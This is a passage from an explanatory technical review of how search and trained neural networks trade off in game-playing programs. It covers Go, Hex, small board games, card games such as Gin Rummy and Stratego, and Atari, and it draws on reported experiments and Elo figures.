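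Blitz favors a searchless network because the short time limit restricts how far a human opponent can calculate. At classical time controls, a grandmaster could spend many minutes checking whether a sacrifice works, while the network would not benefit from the extra time.

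## Trading training against search in Go, Hex and small board games

In chess, 400 simulations per move added more than 400 Elo points to networks that were already strong. More training also makes a network stronger, so a designer could use extra computation for training and let the program play without search. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Researchers have measured this in Hex, and results from Go and several smaller games are also relevant.

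### AlphaGo Zero's network on its own

AlphaGo Zero (2017) came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe training it from random play, without human games, with the loop of search and training that AlphaZero later used. The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They then held a tournament at five seconds per move, which included a player that always chose the network's most probable move.

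| Program | Searches during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3055 |

The network alone was 89 Elo points behind AlphaGo Fan, which gives it an expected score of about 37 per cent. For each move, AlphaGo Fan searched for five seconds on 176 graphics processors, while the network ran once. In two years, better training had made up for almost all of that search. The network was still much weaker than AlphaGo Lee, against which its expected score is about 2 per cent.

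The full AlphaGo Zero is rated 2,130 points above the network alone. By the rating formula, the network would win about five games in a million against the full program. Nobody could play enough games to check this, so the figure depends on results against programs rated between the two.

There is no sign here that better training made search less valuable. In the 2016 AlphaGo tournament, also at five seconds per move, removing search lowered the program's rating by 1,373 points. The gaps are only roughly comparable because the two programs ran on different hardware and searched differently.

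A better network reduces the search needed to reach a given level. After three days of training, an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised processors to its opponent's 48. The network's design also matters. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and gave each the same search and thinking time. Changing to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one gained about 600 more.

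AlphaGo Zero's network used no search during play, but its training used a great deal of it. The three-day run alone produced 4.9 million games at 1,600 simulations per move. At 150 moves per game, that is more than a trillion simulations, and the network learned to predict their results.

Even so, the network was slow to learn about *ladders*, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player threatens a capture with every move and the other keeps escaping, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A person can follow it because each reply is forced. The network probably had difficulty because it has to predict the outcome without playing out the moves, and a single stone on the far side of the board can change that outcome.

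### An exchange rate for Hex

Training and comparing hundreds of AlphaZero programs takes too much compute in Go but is feasible on small Hex boards. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, with 1,024 games per pair. All of them used a 64-node search tree, in training and in these games.

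Hex has a convenient reference point, because the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo, so weaker players have negative ratings. He then took the best rating that any snapshot had reached for each amount of training compute and fitted a curve to these points. Between random play and perfect play, the fit is

$$\text{Elo}=510\log_{10}C-430n-4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and $n$ is the length of the board's side.

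For a 9×9 board, setting the rating to 0 gives $\log_{10}C=8270/510\approx16.2$, or about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations for perfect play. A program trained with a tenth of that is 510 points weaker and should score about 5 per cent against a perfect player. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones also predicted the curves for large boards from those for small ones, and the predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

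Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two games in three. The win rate is the same in a trivial game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Perhaps training in Hex works by sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. In the trivial game, ten times the compute adds 400 Elo points, somewhat less than the 510 in his fit.

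Next, he varied the search. He took a selection of 9×9 snapshots and tested each with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. To keep the same rating, a player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the compute during play. If $T$ is the training compute and $S$ is the compute per move, players of equal strength lie along

$$S\propto T^{-1.18}$$

because $\log_{10}15\approx1.18$.

Suppose a program plays at a certain level with a 512-node search. With ten times as much training and a network of the same size, it could play at that level with 34 nodes, and with a hundred times as much, with two or three. With about 200 times the original training, it would need only one node and would no longer be searching.

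The trade-off is between multiples of training compute and multiples of compute per move, and the absolute amounts are very unequal. Multiplying training compute by ten may add as much compute as millions of moves use, while saving only a little on each move. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than in training, and he was surprised by how easily one could substitute for the other. His explanation, which resembles an argument by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

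As with distillation, whether extra training reduces total compute depends on how much the program will play. If training takes 1 unit of compute and lifetime play takes 10, the total is 11 units. Tripling the training cuts play to about 2.7 units and brings the total below 6. At Jones's rate, total compute is lowest when lifetime play uses about 85 per cent as much compute as training.

### Where the exchange stops

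A program needs at least one evaluation per move, so once its search is down to a single node, more training can make it stronger but can't reduce its search further. Neither training nor search can improve on perfect play. Each snapshot's rating levelled off with more search, and each network's rating levelled off with more training. Once a network's rating has levelled off, further training helps only in a larger network, which needs more compute for every evaluation.

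Jones measured the exchange rate only on the 9×9 board, where a perfect player took under three hours to train on one graphics card. In Go, a harder game, AlphaGo Zero ran about 4,000 simulations per second during its three-day training run, so a five-second search would allow about 20,000, or perhaps fewer with the larger final network. If Go had the same exchange rate as 9×9 Hex, replacing a search of that size would take several thousand times the final network's original 40 days of training. Go may well have a different rate, and there may be no network of practical size that could make use of so much training.

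Like the chess networks, Jones's programs learned from search, so his exchange rate doesn't tell us whether a network could become strong without it.

### Taking search out of training

Earlier evidence suggested that it could not, or at least not easily. In the 9×9 Hex experiments of Anthony and colleagues, alternating search and imitation trained a better network than REINFORCE did. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using a more careful method called KLENT.

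AlphaZero improves its policy by searching and then copying the visit shares. KLENT has a network that estimates the value $Q$ of every legal move in one pass, and it calculates an improved policy $\pi'$ directly from those estimates and the current policy $\pi$:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)+\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and a larger $\alpha$ spreads the probability more evenly over the moves. Ota and colleagues used $\alpha=0.03$ and $\beta=0.1$, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. If the old policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the network estimates their values at 0.1 and 0.2, the new policy gives them probabilities of about 0.47 and 0.53. The program plays from the new policy, and the network learns to imitate it.

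The comparison covered Animal Shogi (a very small form of shogi), Gardner chess (played on a 5×5 board), 9×9 Go, 11×11 Hex and Othello. Every method had the same budget of simulated moves, including those made inside a search. The table gives the win rates in 9×9 Go against a fixed opponent. Neither side searched during these games, so the win rates reflect what the networks had learned.

| Simulations per move in training | After 800 million simulated moves | After 4,800 million |
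|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2 | 8% | 18% |
| AlphaZero, 4 | 61% | 85% |
| AlphaZero, 8 | 69% | 86% |
| AlphaZero, 16 | 57% | 89% |
| AlphaZero, 32 | 34% | 83% |
| AlphaZero, 64 | 15% | 72% |
| KLENT, none | 89% | Not tested |

The AlphaZero rows show the trade-off Braun described between search length and the number of training games. At 64 simulations per move, 800 million simulated moves yield only about 12 million positions to learn from. The best setting rose from 8 simulations per move to 16 with the larger budget, so more search is worthwhile when training is long.

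KLENT reached 89 per cent with no search, and AlphaZero needed four to five times the budget to match it. The difference in time was smaller. In 9×9 Go, KLENT overtook the fixed opponent in a little over 25 per cent less time than the AlphaZero methods. Ota and colleagues caution that their results don't show which method would end up stronger with unlimited compute.

They think KLENT gains most where there are many legal moves, because each search then takes more computation. The results in Go and Hex, which average 42 and 91 legal moves, fit this explanation. So do the results in Animal Shogi and Gardner chess, which have fewer than 10 and where KLENT was only about level with the search-based methods. Othello doesn't fit, because it averages 8 legal moves and KLENT had a clear advantage there too.

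Training without search doesn't guarantee a good network. In 9×9 Go, the win rates of several other search-free methods never rose above a few per cent. When Ota and colleagues removed the $\alpha$ term from KLENT, its win rate in Animal Shogi rose to 75 per cent and then fell, as the policy stopped exploring alternatives.

KLENT's networks were trained without search but could still guide it. With 800 simulations per move on both sides, they won an average of 77 per cent of their games against the fixed opponents across the five games. Networks from Gumbel AlphaZero, an AlphaZero variant designed to learn from fewer simulations, won 54 per cent. In Hex, KLENT's networks won 98 per cent and Gumbel AlphaZero's won 47 per cent, but in Animal Shogi Gumbel AlphaZero was slightly ahead.

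Ota and colleagues also held KLENT's 9×9 Go network fixed and varied its search from 0 to 800 simulations, against an opponent that always used 800. Training without search had produced a good network with little compute, but the program still got stronger as its search grew. Each move took 0.0007 seconds without search and 1.4 seconds with 800 simulations, about 1,900 times as long.

### Written heuristics, trained networks and search

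Search needs a game's rules but no training on the game, and it can use any evaluation. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to write both the search and the evaluation as code. The model repeatedly edited a general search procedure and a set of heuristics for each game, and the system kept the versions that played best.

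Some of the test games had only written descriptions, which software turned into working programs. In about 70 per cent of 360 such games, the new search procedures ranked above a standard AlphaZero-type search at 50 milliseconds per move. Because this compares only search procedures, it doesn't show whether searching with such a program beats asking a language model to choose the moves directly.

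Another experiment separates the effect of the heuristics from that of search. For each game, Li and colleagues tested a small trained network and five sets of written heuristics from independent runs, each with and without search. Below are the average scores for the eight board games. Players that searched used 1,600 simulations per move.

| Game | Network: with search against without | Written heuristics: with search against without | Network against heuristics, no search | Network against heuristics, both searching |
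|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50.0% | 60.5% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| Checkers | 70.1% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Othello | 87.5% | 100.0% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Gomoku | 99.9% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shogi | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Hex 13×13 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Go 9×9 | 66.1% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Go 13×13 | 77.8% | 92.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Search helped both kinds of player in every game except chess, where it didn't help the network. The network's value estimates hardly changed from one quiet move to the next, so the search kept to the network's first choice, and every game ended in a draw by repetition.

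Checkers is the only game in which search seems to have changed the winner. Without search, the network scored 60.0 per cent against the heuristics, with a standard error of 11.5 across the five runs. When both sides searched, it averaged between 34.9 per cent (± 6.1) at 100 simulations and 45.0 per cent (± 8.9) at 1,600. Search helped the heuristics more. With it, they scored 82 per cent against their own unsearched version at 100 simulations and 100 per cent at 1,600, while the network only drew with its unsearched version until the search reached 800 simulations.

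The evidence for a reversal is weak, however. Both 60.0 and 45.0 are less than one standard error from an even score, and in one of the five runs the network won 78 per cent of its games with the longest search. Players that always choose the same move in a given position also tend to repeat games, so the hundred or more games played for each score without search may include few different ones.

In the other seven board games, the written heuristics won easily with or without search. This is weak evidence about trained networks in general, because the ones tested were small and Li and colleagues trained them at far below AlphaZero's scale. The specialised programs they used as outside opponents better show what a strong network can do.

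KataGo is a leading Go program built around a trained network. At its weakest setting, it makes one evaluation per move, so it plays straight from the network. Against this setting, the written heuristics with 1,600 simulations scored 9.6 per cent (± 2.7) on a 9×9 board and 2.2 per cent (± 1.0) on a 13×13 board. KataHex, a similar program for Hex, won every game at one evaluation per move. In these matches, a well-trained network without search easily beat a long search with a poor evaluation.

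These results can't show how much search would add to KataGo. KataGo did no better with 200 evaluations per move on the 9×9 board, where the heuristics scored 11.6 per cent (± 4.9). The heuristics may have been too weak for the extra strength to show.

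## When search makes play worse

In the experiments so far, extra search usually made a program stronger and occasionally made no difference. It can also make a program weaker, even one that has the exact rules. One cause is error in the estimates that the search compares. In games with hidden cards or pieces, a search may also plan later moves using information that the player won't have. Programs that have to learn how a game works, such as some that play Atari games, may also simulate its future incorrectly.

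### The highest of many estimates

Turner and Baker's objection to search relies on the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler described for decision analysis in general (*The optimizer’s curse*, 2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than predicted, because a favourable error probably helped it come top.

Suppose ten moves are all worth 0.50, and a value network scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the ten errors averages about 0.15, so the top-scoring move gets an average score of about 0.65 when it is worth 0.50. The average overestimate is 0.08 with three moves and 0.20 with thirty.

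The program loses nothing here, because all the moves are equally good. The curse makes play worse when the network scores bad moves less reliably than good ones. For example, a position might have one familiar move worth 0.50, which the network scores correctly. The other moves are unusual and worth 0.40, and their scores have the same random errors as before. With one unusual move, the program wrongly picks it 16 per cent of the time. With ten, it picks an unusual move 82 per cent of the time, and with thirty, more than 99 per cent, so it would play better if it considered fewer moves.

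The risk is smaller when moves differ greatly in value. If the ten unusual moves were worth 0.20, the program would choose one of them only about 1 per cent of the time. Similarly, Smith and Winkler found in their simulations that the average disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, and their 2007 correction to the figures did not change this pattern.

Their remedy is Bayesian. The decision-maker moves each estimate towards the value that such options usually have, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. If unusual moves are worth $m$ on average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an estimate $x$ becomes

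$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x-m)$$

With $m=0.40$, $\tau=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a score of 0.55 falls to 0.43, and the program goes back to the familiar move. AlphaZero's policy network is a rougher safeguard, because it steers the search away from most unusual moves.

### Game-tree pathology

Minimax search can also make errors grow with depth. Around 1980, Nau and Beal found artificial games in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Researchers call this *game-tree pathology* or *lookahead pathology*.

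In a simple example, every position in a game has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move, and an evaluator misjudges 5 per cent of positions at every depth. If both moves lose, a search one move ahead wrongly rates the position as won when the evaluator misjudges either of the next two positions, which happens almost 10 per cent of the time. If exactly one move wins, the search misses the win about 5 per cent of the time. Searching greatly reduces the error only when both moves win, because the evaluator then has to misjudge both of the next positions.

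The total effect depends on how common these cases are. Suppose that the results of neighbouring positions are unrelated and that the player to move is winning in 62 per cent of positions (the share that stays constant from one ply to the next). The error rate then rises from 5 per cent with no search to 7 per cent at two plies and nearly 11 per cent at four.

If the four positions two plies ahead all have the same result, the search works more like a vote, and its error rate falls below 1 per cent. Nearby positions in real games tend to resemble each other. A chess player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead two plies later. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), this dependence is the most common explanation of why real games avoid pathology. The benefit in real games is smaller than in the example, because an evaluator that misjudges one position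 will often misjudge similar ones.

Real games also produce wins at many depths, and a search that reaches a checkmate scores it exactly. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) tested whether this matters by running one program with two evaluation functions. Minimax was pathological with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

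*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared several possible causes of pathology. Pathology is worst when each position has many legal moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation can return only a few different scores, according to the summary of these findings in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022).

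How often this happens in real games is less clear. Nau and colleagues also ran experiments on two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah (a game of moving seeds between pits) and the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle). They found pathological situations in all three games and concluded that these were more common than people had thought. Nguyen and Ramanujan read the same work as showing that pathology is not widespread in real games. The two readings are compatible, since a deeper search can do worse in some positions and still win more games. *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies that found a strong correlation between deeper search and better play.

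Monte Carlo tree search mostly averages values instead of maximising and minimising them, but averages can also mislead. Nguyen and Ramanujan designed games in which a player with a won position always has at least one winning move, and every other move gives the win away with a fixed probability. In the harshest version, that probability is 1, so only one move keeps the win. With two moves per position in this version, 75 per cent of the positions two plies after a won position are also wins for that player, compared with 50 per cent after a lost position. Six plies ahead, the figures are 67 and 66 per cent. If a search spread its visits evenly, its averages for won and lost positions would therefore get closer as it went deeper, making them harder to tell apart even with a perfect evaluator.

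Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that MCTS can be pathological with a perfect evaluator, but only for extreme settings. For a search of 100 positions, their proof requires an exploration constant of at least about 330. Practical programs normally use a value near 1 and don't spread their visits evenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found pathology experimentally in a range of these artificial games.

Many chess positions are also unforgiving. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to check about 20,000 positions in each of several samples. In 40 to 50 per cent of positions, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves changed which side Stockfish evaluated as winning. Yet Leela's network played more than 400 Elo points stronger with 400 simulations of MCTS than with one-ply look-ahead. Unforgiving positions are evidently not enough to make search harmful when a good policy network directs it towards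 the right moves.

### Planning with knowledge the player won't have

Hidden information causes a different kind of error, which would remain even with a perfect evaluator and unlimited time. A chess program can search forward from the current position because the whole board is visible, but a player in a card game sees only part of the current position.

The obvious solution is *determinised search*. The program randomly deals the unseen cards to fit what it has observed, and searches the resulting game as though everyone could see all the cards. It repeats this for many deals and plays the move with the best average result.

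Suppose the opponent holds one card, which is equally likely to be a king or a queen. The player can accept a safe result worth 0.6, or continue and name the card on the next turn, which is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Continuing is worth 0.5 on average, so the player should take the safe result. A determinised search first deals the opponent a king, finds that naming the king wins, and values continuing at 1. It then deals a queen and gets 1 again, because naming the queen wins. The average is 1, so the program continues and wins only half the time.

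This mistake is called *strategy fusion*. The search has combined two strategies, "name the king" and "name the queen", that the player can't combine because both deals look the same to the player. Dealing a thousand times instead of twice would give the same wrong answer. A determinised search also assigns no value to bluffing or to finding out what the opponent holds, because all the cards are visible in the games it searches.

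Determinised search has a second defect called *non-locality*, where the value of a position can depend on choices in other parts of the game. If an opponent with a king would probably have ended the game earlier, continued play makes a queen more likely. A program that deals the two cards with equal probability ignores this evidence.

### Gin Rummy

*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) compared determinised search with trained networks in Gin Rummy. Each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into runs and sets. A player can end the hand by "knocking" when the leftover cards add up to ten points or less. The search used no trained network and dealt the opponent's hand and the stock uniformly at random from the unseen cards.

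Kelidari and colleagues measured every player against a fixed, rule-based expert. They also tested an "oracle" version of the search that could see the hidden cards.

| Player | Win rate against the expert |
|---|---|
| Fair search, 10 rollouts per move | 10% |
| Fair search, 30 rollouts | 17% |
| Fair search, 60 rollouts | 21% |
| Fair search, 120 rollouts | 26% |
| Best trained network, no search | 34% |
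| Oracle search, 10 rollouts | 41% |
| Oracle search, 120 rollouts | 85% |

Trained networks also won 66 to 69 per cent of games against the fair search when it used 60 rollouts. The best network took about 0.0003 seconds per move on one processor thread, while the search took one to two seconds.

The fair search's win rate rose with every increase in rollouts, so more search did not make play worse. But the best network, a learned heuristic, had a higher win rate at every budget tested and used at most a few thousandths of the search's time.

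The oracle search avoids strategy fusion, but it also sees the hidden information, which would help any player that could use it. The difference between 26 and 85 per cent therefore doesn't show how much strategy fusion alone hurts play. Kelidari and colleagues gave a network the opponent's hand as an extra input, and it won 24.7 per cent of games against the expert, compared with 25.5 per cent for similar networks without it. They can't tell whether the network's size, training or lack of look-ahead kept it from using the cards.

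The strongest player without access to hidden cards was the expert itself. Even the best trained network won only 34 per cent of games against it. The expert works out the best arrangement of its own hand exactly, follows simple rules for drawing and discarding, and knocks as soon as it can. It ignores most of the cards already discarded and does not estimate the opponent's hand. This strategy is close to the kind of simple rule that Gigerenzer studies, although it was written by hand rather than learned. It depends on having the right rule, however. When Kelidari and colleagues made the expert wait for a complete hand, its win rate against their earlier self-play champion fell from 70 to 15 per cent.

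### Searching over beliefs

Search can avoid strategy fusion. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, a program that extends the loop of search and training to games with hidden information. ReBeL replaces the ordinary position with a *public belief state*, which is the probability of each possible hidden situation, given what all the players have seen and the strategies they are using.

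In the example, the public belief state before the guess gives the king and the queen a 50 per cent chance each. A search over such states has to choose one guessing strategy for the whole state, so it correctly values continuing at 0.5.

An opponent's actions can change the belief state. Suppose the opponent may bet before the guess, and always bets with a king but only one time in three with a queen. After a bet, the probability of a king is

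$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times\frac13}=0.75$$

Naming the king would now win with probability 0.75, better than the safe 0.6. If the opponent started betting every time, a bet would reveal nothing and the value would return to 0.5. Only the opponent's strategy would differ between the two cases, since the cards and the public history would be the same. An ordinary position in a card game therefore has no fixed value for a network to learn, which is why AlphaZero-style search is not theoretically sound for such games.

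A program can keep a probability for every hidden possibility only if there are few enough of them. In Texas hold'em poker, this is feasible because a player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards. Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the identities of their pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. The collectible card game Legends of Code and Magic has about $2^{101}$ hidden states, or $2.5\times10^{30}$, at the start of a battle. Programs for such games have to sample the possibilities or do without search.

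### Legends of Code and Magic

The leading program for Legends of Code and Magic, ByteRL, plays without search. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, trained a different network to imitate the runner-up in a 2022 competition and then added search. Players complete a whole turn before the opponent replies. Rubin's program first uses the policy network to list plans for the turn. It then samples possible hands and decks for the opponent, plays one reply turn in each, and scores the results with the value network. It carries out the plan with the best average score.

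Adding search raised the network's win rate against ByteRL, the champion, from 26.8 per cent to 51.35 per cent, a gain of about 184 Elo points. The second figure comes from 10,000 games, a number Rubin fixed in advance, and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 50.37 to 52.33. The program kept within the competition's limit of 200 milliseconds per move.

Play kept improving as the search widened from 12 to 96 plans. This suggests that the optimiser's curse did not dominate, because if it had, considering more plans should have made play worse. Sampling more than about 32 deals or looking further ahead brought no further benefit, so most of the gain came from judging the outcome of a complete turn.

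The program's win rate also depended on how its search estimated the opponent's cards. In tests without a time limit, the program won 50.5 per cent of games when it treated all the available cards as equally likely, 56.6 per cent when it used the runner-up's typical choices, and 59.6 per cent when it had the opponent's deck list.

Rubin also checked three properties that earlier research had linked to success with determinised search. In this game, play quickly reduces the number of possible hidden states. Different possible deals usually lead to the same winner, so mistakes about individual cards often don't matter. Neither player has a strong advantage.

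A program with an unsound search might be easy to exploit even if it does well against ordinary opponents. To test this, Rubin trained an attacker to beat each program. The attacker's win rate settled at 90 per cent against ByteRL and at 62 and 69 per cent against two versions of the search. Each result comes from one training run, and the searches in this test knew the opponent's deck.

Rubin's program beat ByteRL with some help from the test conditions. It used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, well over the competition's limit of 256 megabytes, and relied on a graphics processor that the competition may not have allowed. Both players used decks chosen by ByteRL, so the result covers only the battle, not the choice of cards. These conditions affect the comparison with ByteRL more than the comparison between the same network with and without search.

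### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's identity stays hidden until it fights another. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) played without search. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, and that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

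Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that does search. It has a policy–value network, trained by self-play, and a *belief network*, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of those pieces. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 plies with the policy–value network choosing for both sides, and averages the value estimates of the final positions. Then it adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves with better averages and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws.

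The strength of Ataraxos depended heavily on how the search used its estimates:

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| 10 plies, 200 rollouts | 2169 |
| 40 plies, 1,000 rollouts | 2218 |
| The same, with a belief that ignores how good players move | 2148 |
| The same, without the penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 |

The full search gained 123 points, but without the penalty it made the program 362 points weaker than no search. The penalty works almost like the $\beta$ term in KLENT's formula, with $\beta=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.002$. If the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the search values them at 0.50 and 0.51, their probabilities with the penalty become about 0.58 and 0.42. Without it, the second move gets more than 99 per cent, even though the two values are noisy averages that differ by only 0.01.

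Besides being affected by noise, the unrestrained search overfits to peculiarities of its own network, Sokota and colleagues explain. That network plays the opponent's moves in the rollouts, so the search finds moves that work well against it and then plays them against opponents who respond differently. This is the clearest case here of search harming a strong player, and the same rules, network and number of rollouts produced both the gain and the loss. The exact sizes of the gain and the loss are uncertain because good Stratego players have to randomise, which compresses the Elo differences between them.

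The advance over DeepNash can't all be credited to search, because Sokota and colleagues also improved the training. They estimate that their training cost less than \$8,000, compared with \$3 million to \$4.5 million for DeepNash. The 123 points measure how much search helps Ataraxos. The two programs never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody knows how far ahead of DeepNash the Ataraxos network is without search.

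In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per side, the network won 50-game series against three of the top four players without search. It beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, the program beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although by then he had experience of its style. Its score rose from 55 to 67 per cent, but 50 games per series are too few to rule out luck. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a policy network for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The network trained by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

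A larger test in the Chinese card game dou dizhu supports the value of search. Across 10,000 deals, each replayed with the sides swapped, Ataraxos outscored its own network alone by 0.107 points per game, with a standard error of 0.012.

### Why the card-game results differ

The Gin Rummy study made a different comparison from the others, so its result does not necessarily conflict with theirs. Kelidari and colleagues compared trained networks with search that used no network. Rubin and Sokota and colleagues compared a network with the same network plus search. The Gin Rummy search may have lost because it evaluated positions badly. AlphaGo's policy network similarly beat a search that relied on simple patterns and rollouts.

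The programs also differ in what happens after they guess the hidden cards. Ataraxos continues each rollout with a network that receives only the information the player would have, so its moves can't depend on the guess. Rubin's program assembles complete plans for its turn before it samples any cards, then scores each plan by its average result over the sampled deals. If the player's guess in the king-and-queen example were part of the same turn, each plan would name one card for both deals, and the program would correctly value continuing at 0.5. Both designs avoid most of the strategy fusion in a player's own choices, although Rubin describes the method as theoretically unsound.

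Kelidari and colleagues blame strategy fusion for the weakness of their search. However, they describe the search as using an *information-set tree*, which normally combines the statistics for positions that the player can't tell apart and should therefore reduce fusion. They didn't test the effect of fusion separately, so it is hard to say how much it weakened the search.

Poor guesses about the hidden cards probably don't fully explain this either. Rubin's search still matched ByteRL when it treated all available cards as equally likely, and search still made Ataraxos about 50 points stronger when a crude guess replaced its belief network. The games may also differ in the three properties that Rubin found favourable in Legends of Code and Magic, which nobody has measured in Gin Rummy.

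A direct test would add Rubin's kind of search to one of the Gin Rummy networks. Kelidari and colleagues trained their networks with a method that also learns to estimate values, so most of the parts already exist. If the combined player lost to the network alone, that would be much stronger evidence against search in card games than a loss by a search without learned evaluation.

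## Atari, Tetris and other simple reinforcement-learning environments

Atari games test look-ahead under different conditions from board and card games. The screen changes 60 times a second, and the player scores points throughout the game and has a fraction of a second to choose each action. Researchers run the games in an emulator, software that reproduces the original console. A program that can copy and restart the emulator can use it as an exact simulator for search, while a program that receives only the screen image has to play without search or learn how the game works.

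### Searching in the emulator

*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) compared players with and without search on seven Atari games. The player without search was DQN, a neural network that takes in the last four frames and estimates the future points from each action. It usually plays the action with the highest estimate. The other player used UCT, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, with no neural network. In most games, it simulated 10,000 lines of play of up to 300 steps before each action and averaged the points they earned.

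The search scored higher than DQN in every game, but it took seconds to choose each action. Both players acted every fourth frame in all but one game, which would leave about 0.07 seconds per action in real-time play. A network of DQN's design needs about 0.0001 seconds. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network of that design to imitate the search's choices from 800 games, which took days of computation to collect for each Atari title.

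| Game | DQN | Network trained on the search | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

All three players took 5 per cent of their actions at random. The distilled network beat DQN in every game except Pong, where both were close to the maximum of 21. It reached 83 per cent of the search's score in Seaquest but only 28 per cent in Space Invaders. Look-ahead may not account for all of the gap between the network and the search, because the search could read the full game state from the emulator's memory, while the network received only the screen image.

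The network in the table learned partly from situations it had reached itself, because after the first 200 games it chose the actions and the search only supplied the correct ones to learn from. This raised the Enduro score from 558 to 601, and from 581 to 670 with twice as many games. The extra training that Miłosz and colleagues gave a chess network also addressed the mismatch between the positions a network learns from and those it meets in play.

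Guo and colleagues also trained a network to predict the search's value for every action. It scored much lower than the network that copied the search's actions in Beam Rider (2,405 against 5,342) and Seaquest, but slightly higher in Q*bert. In chess, however, Ruoss and colleagues found that learning values gave the stronger player. One possible reason is that Atari scores vary far more from one moment to the next than between two actions at the same moment, so a network can predict the values fairly well and still rank the actions badly.

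The distilled network also copied a weakness of the search. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the 300 steps the search looked ahead, so neither the search nor the network pursued that reward.

### A simulator learned from play

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without an emulator or the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a learned simulator with three parts:

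$$s^0=h(o_1,\ldots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent screens, into a list of numbers $s^0$, called the hidden state. The function $g$ takes this hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward $r$ and the next hidden state. The function $f$, like AlphaZero's network, gives a probability for each action and a value for the state. MuZero then runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, using $g$ in place of the game's rules.

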